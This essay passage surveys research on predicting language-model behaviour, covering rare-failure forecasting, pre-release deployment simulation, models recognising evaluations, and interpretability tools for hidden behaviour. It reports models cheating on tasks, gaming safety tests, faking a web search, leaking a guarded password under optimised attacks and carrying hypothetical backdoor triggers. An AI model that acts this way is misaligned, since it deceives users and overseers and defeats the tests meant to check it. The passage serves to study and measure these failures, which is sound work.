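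A chess tutor of this kind might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It could then set puzzles just beyond what she can solve alone, and perhaps invent a word for an idea that human players have never named. Asking her to recognise the idea in new positions would show whether she had learned it. The same kind of test works outside chess. If a model teaches someone that it rates flowery answers highly, that person should be able to predict which of two new answers it will rate higher.

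The paper proposes this but reports no experiment. According to the paper, experiments will probably be difficult because the learner's replies shape the lesson. Two people who ask the same model the same question will soon be having different conversations, so a researcher can't easily repeat a lesson or isolate what made it work. Models also often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can't state the grammar they use. The paper expresses hope that the user and the model could work out some of the reasons together.

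A more serious difficulty is that the method needs a cooperative model. The paper warns that a deceptive model could mislead its user or leave important behaviour out of the conversation, and recommends examining a model's internals directly when the stakes are high. It also describes combining the two approaches, with researchers altering parts of the model while it explains what is changing, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it.

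Hong and Roth's results suggest that even an honest tutor could do harm. A few sentences of explanation raised people's confidence by more than a point out of five, and a tutor that knew how its pupil thinks might raise it further, whether or not the pupil's predictions became more accurate. Because pupils' own sense of having understood is poor evidence, they need to make scored predictions on new cases as well as talk with the tutor.

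### Whether mathematicians understand AI proofs

Mathematics is a useful test outside games because people expect a proof to explain why a result is true as well as establish that it is. In 2026 the evidence was mixed. Experts could follow GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations well enough to find errors in the human solutions. But Alpöge did not yet understand all of the Riemann proof he had produced with Claude, and even the shortened version is a lot to take in.

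Some mathematicians may only need more time. People have also taken years to absorb difficult human proofs, so what mathematicians understand after a few weeks is weak evidence of what they will eventually understand. But AI systems can now produce results faster than people can study them, and authors have less need to understand a result before publishing it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Under the experimental rules, each author may submit at most five papers, which are listed publicly under the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions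 each, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026.

The committee's remark is an expert judgement, not a measurement of how many authors fail to understand their papers. The rise in submissions doesn't measure this either, because an author can use AI and still follow every step.

Understanding a proof also differs from understanding the model that found it. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, someone who understood every line of the proof would know why the hypothesis is true, but might be unable to predict which problem Claude would solve next or how. To show that the proof had taught them something about Claude, they would have to predict how it would approach a related problem before seeing its solution.

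The video requirement tests only whether an author understands the proof, and an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI system. A question about a change to the proof would be harder to prepare for. For example, a reviewer could weaken one of the assumptions and ask which step would fail first. The answer would probably show whether the author had understood the argument or memorised a script.

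## Whether success on test cases carries over to rare or hidden behaviour

Every way of keeping the standard relies on testing predictions, which people can do only by seeing what the model does. Turner's developers would predict a model's behaviour on a few hundred prompts, the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study predicted a model's output on ordinary census cases, and people would trust an AI predictor because of its record of correct answers. The behaviour people most want to predict is hard to test this way, because it may be too rare to turn up, depend on a kind of input nobody has tried, or be too dangerous to bring about on purpose. A good score helps with these cases only if the skill behind it carries over to them.

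### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a model deletes a user's files once in every 10,000 tasks. Someone who always predicts that it won't, and understands nothing about the model, would probably get a perfect score on 1,000 random tasks, because the chance that none of them ends in a deletion is

$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$

If a predictor gets all 1,000 test cases right, the $3/n$ rule puts its error rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But an error rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 errors in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one error in a million would take three million correct predictions in a row. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by numbers of uses, and notes that this calculation assumes the uses are independent. If one attacker finds a prompt that works and shares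 it, the total number of errors could be much higher.

Accuracy can even rank predictors in the wrong order. Take a million tasks, of which 100 end in deleted files:

| Predictor | Deletions caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no deletion" | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Warns about 1,000 of the tasks | 90 of 100 | 910 | 99.91% |

The second predictor makes about nine times as many mistakes, but is far more useful to anyone who has time to review 1,000 tasks. The share of bad cases caught shows this difference, but it has to be reported with the number of false alarms, since a predictor that warned about everything would catch every deletion. Another test is to show the predictor one bad case and one harmless one and ask which is which. Guessing scores 50% on this test, however rare the bad cases are.

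Some predictors give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score for these predictors that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The paper's own method often scored best when both kinds of error were penalised about equally, but a method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

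Calculating any of these scores requires examples of the bad behaviour. To show with 95% confidence that a predictor catches at least 90% of deletions, a tester needs to try it on 29 deletions without a miss, because $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$. Finding 29 deletions by sampling tasks at random would take about 290,000 tasks. The tester could instead write prompts that provoke deletions, but the score would then be for provoked deletions, which may have different causes from unprovoked ones.

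### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

When a failure is much rarer than one in $n$, a sample of $n$ cases will almost always contain none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a sample with no failures can't distinguish a chance of one in $10^{10}$ from one in $10^{20}$. But a model that refuses a dangerous request usually had a small chance of complying, and researchers can measure that chance even if the model never complies.

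Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these chances to forecast failures in much larger sets of queries than they had tested:

1. For each test query, measure $p$, the probability that the model gives a particular harmful output.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
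4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in $n$ would reach.

If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the line is

$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$

and setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast

$\psi_n = -\dfrac{\ln n + b}{a}$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

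Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but counting failures in the test would often have given an estimate of zero.

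The experiments mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would get such an answer on more than half of attempts.

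This is a coarse prediction about a whole set of queries. A manager who learns that about one query in 50,000 will get past a model's safeguards can decide whether to release the model, but doesn't know which queries will succeed or why.

The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

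They explain how a rare kind of input can cause such errors. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one of these attacks, but a set of 44 has about an 87% chance of containing none. If the set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. No forecaster who sees only ordinary prompts can do better than the line if the model's responses to them carry no information about its responses to the attacks.

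Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model so that the forecasts would be more accurate. Vafa and colleagues had similarly suggested building models that fail where people expect. In the password game, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. A gentler version cut the error on toxic prompts by a factor of about three. But when they trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. This is possible because a model that fails often can be easy to predict. The models they trained this way had at most eight billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the largest models.

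Other researchers have made small probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$ and $q(x)$ is the altered model's, the estimate from $k$ answers is

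$\dfrac{1}{k}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\dfrac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the alteration made ten times likelier therefore counts as a tenth of one. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model by concentrating their samples on half-written answers that seem likely to turn harmful.

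The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rephrasing raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Someone who had seen Phi-4 refuse the original question a thousand times would naturally predict that it would refuse the new wording too, and would be wrong almost one time in five. This also makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour on cases similar to one already seen, because questions that look almost identical to a person may not be similar for the model.

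Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst cases on held-out queries. But the queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every request probably had wordings in both the held-out set and the rest. The result is good evidence that the forecasts carry over to new wordings, but weaker evidence that they carry over to new kinds of request.

### Checking a forecast after release

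Developers can test whether behaviour before release predicts behaviour in use by writing down a forecast and checking it later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI:

1. Take real conversations with an older model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
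3. Use an AI grader to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs in the replies.
4. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare.

Researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and looked back at three earlier releases. Among the kinds that an older method also covered, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time when a rate changed by at least half. The older method, which used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time.

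Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they usually did better where the rates had changed substantially. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which they think engineers can reduce.

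The researchers froze their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real figures, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the check was slightly less strict than a true advance forecast. OpenAI now uses simulation more widely. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol.

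These forecasts are useful, but they don't show that anyone can simulate the model, because the new model writes every reply itself and the researchers only count the bad ones. The counts are also unlikely to include very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

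*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict a new model's failures from its training data before training begins. When the researchers removed the examples that their forecasts flagged, the trained model did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour. But the improvement hardly carried over to open-ended situations, where an audit found little advantage over keeping all the data.

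### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recounts earlier research in which leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance, though not as well as people. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify such records, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution". Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as well as American models.

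Researchers often measure whether a model recognises tests by looking for remarks about being tested in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from the UK AI Security Institute about two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for version 4.5. Without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

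Models can behave worse in tests than in use, although the usual worry is that they will behave better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a test of whether they respected warnings and in roughly similar real coding tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. What the models inferred about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise argues that a single figure for how often models recognise tests is misleading, because different ideas about a test's purpose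 affect behaviour differently.

A gap like this limits what a score on test cases can show. Suppose that the test and real cases matched perfectly, and that a person correctly predicted every test result and expected the same results in real use. Then

$\text{share wrong in use} \geq \left|\,\text{success rate in use} - \text{success rate in test}\,\right|$

For the model with the largest gap, this person would score 100% on the test but be wrong about at least 37% of the real cases. Hsu and Arnesen's cases matched only approximately, so these figures are only illustrative.

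The person could avoid these errors by predicting how the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. This is a case of counterfactual simulation, in which the edit is a clue that the task is a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated 7% of the time instead of 34%. The same line had hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 53% of the time instead of 57%. Someone who had learned from Fable 5.1 that such a line makes little difference would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

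peralice, who calls the results tentative, also found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of a set of tasks designed to tempt it. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flaw in its scoring. Predicting "it won't cheat" would have worked well on most of the traps and failed on the task that nobody had designed as one.

Anthropic reports that recognising tests has so far had only modest effects on the behaviour of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem may be smaller for some models than for others. More realistic tests also help. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in Williams and colleagues' simulations as it did in real use. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the tasks where the worst failures could occur. A model given such a task could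 reasonably infer that it is being tested, however realistic the details are.

### Whether knowledge of a mechanism helps

Researchers could account for test recognition if they could detect it inside the model. Donnelly and colleagues checked whether current tools can detect it. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared on nearly all questions from a general-knowledge exam and in about 15% of ordinary conversations. The researchers then tried to predict whether the symbol would appear, using the model's internal activity before that point.

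The researchers tried simple classifiers, a method that translates internal activity into likely words, and a second model that answers questions about that activity. None of these tools did consistently better than chance, even though the model was mostly responding to conspicuous clues such as exam questions. The researchers had built the tools on the original model, before the extra training, so that the tools couldn't simply learn what the symbol meant. But that training may have changed how the model represents tests, which would make the tools look worse than they are.

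This result is compatible with Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. A tool can separate two large groups of cases quite well by their differences in style without showing whether the model recognised any particular case as a test.

Other researchers have had more success with mechanisms they already understood. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a Llama model would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly. (They are a different group from the builders of the decoder.) In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. Their best method worked like this:

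1. Find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on a new question and copy out that stored result.
3. Insert it into the model's work on old questions that it had answered correctly.
4. If the answers change as the mechanism implies they should, predict that the model's answer to the new question is right.

The new questions had unfamiliar currency signs, spelling mistakes, other languages or different wording. The researchers scored each method by how often it rated a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. With a changed currency format, this method scored 86%, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. On a task of identifying which person a sentence refers to, it scored almost 100% in a new language, against 77% for confidence. It scored highest in eight of the ten altered settings.

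The method did well because it checked whether the model was still using the mechanism that had produced correct answers before. A model's confidence can stay high after that mechanism has stopped working. Huang and colleagues report that the method had no advantage over confidence on exam questions from many subjects. They attribute this to their very incomplete account of how the model answers those questions.

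They also had to run the model on each new question before they could predict whether its answer was right. Gao and colleagues' work on a bracket circuit is better evidence for simulatability, because they predicted errors on long lists before testing the model on any. But their model was far smaller, and they had chosen a circuit that looked simple.

Neither study involved hidden behaviour, which is harder to predict because knowing one mechanism doesn't rule out others. Researchers who fully understood how a model normally handles files could still miss a separate circuit that deletes them when the input contains a secret code. To know whether the model has such a circuit, they would have to find it or show that nothing else in the model can override the mechanism they understand. Gross and colleagues' work suggests that ruling out an override is very difficult even for a one-layer model.

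### Results that would change minds

An experiment could test whether skill at predicting ordinary behaviour carries over to rare behaviour. Researchers could train 60 copies of a capable model and give 30 of them a harmful habit that appears on about one input in 10,000. People who had learned to predict the model well would study the copies' internals and their behaviour on 1,000 ordinary inputs. They would then say which copies have the habit and which inputs trigger it, before anyone ran those inputs.

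If they found all 30 habits with few false alarms, doubters would have good evidence that such people can find at least 90% of habits of this kind. Supporters would have to stop treating scores on ordinary behaviour as evidence about rare failures if the best predictors of ordinary behaviour found no more habits than the worst predictors.

Doubters could fairly object that planted habits may be easier to find than natural ones, as Karvonen and colleagues suspect of planted secrets. A prediction like Gao and colleagues' would be more convincing if it concerned a widely used model. Researchers would use a mechanism they had found to predict a rare failure, and users' conversations would later confirm it. Several such predictions would be strong evidence that knowledge of a model's internals helps predict its behaviour in untested cases. Supporters should be less confident if predictions based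 on well-tested mechanisms repeatedly missed rare failures.

The natural benchmark for forecasts of how often a model will misbehave is the previous model's record. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 didn't beat it overall. If forecasts beat it over several releases, including one with substantially new abilities, that should persuade people who doubt that tests predict behaviour in use. Large errors whenever a model gained a new ability would support their doubts, since people most need forecasts when abilities are new.

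The dispute about test recognition depends on whether the gap between models' behaviour in tests and in real use grows as they get better at telling the two apart. If it does, a prediction score from recognisable tests would become a less reliable guide to real use with each generation. Recognition would matter little to the score if the gap stayed small even in models that recognise nearly every test.

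No such experiment could test Hubinger's RSA-2048 example, because nobody can write the input that would trigger the bad behaviour. A person could predict that behaviour only by finding the part of the model that checks for the factors.
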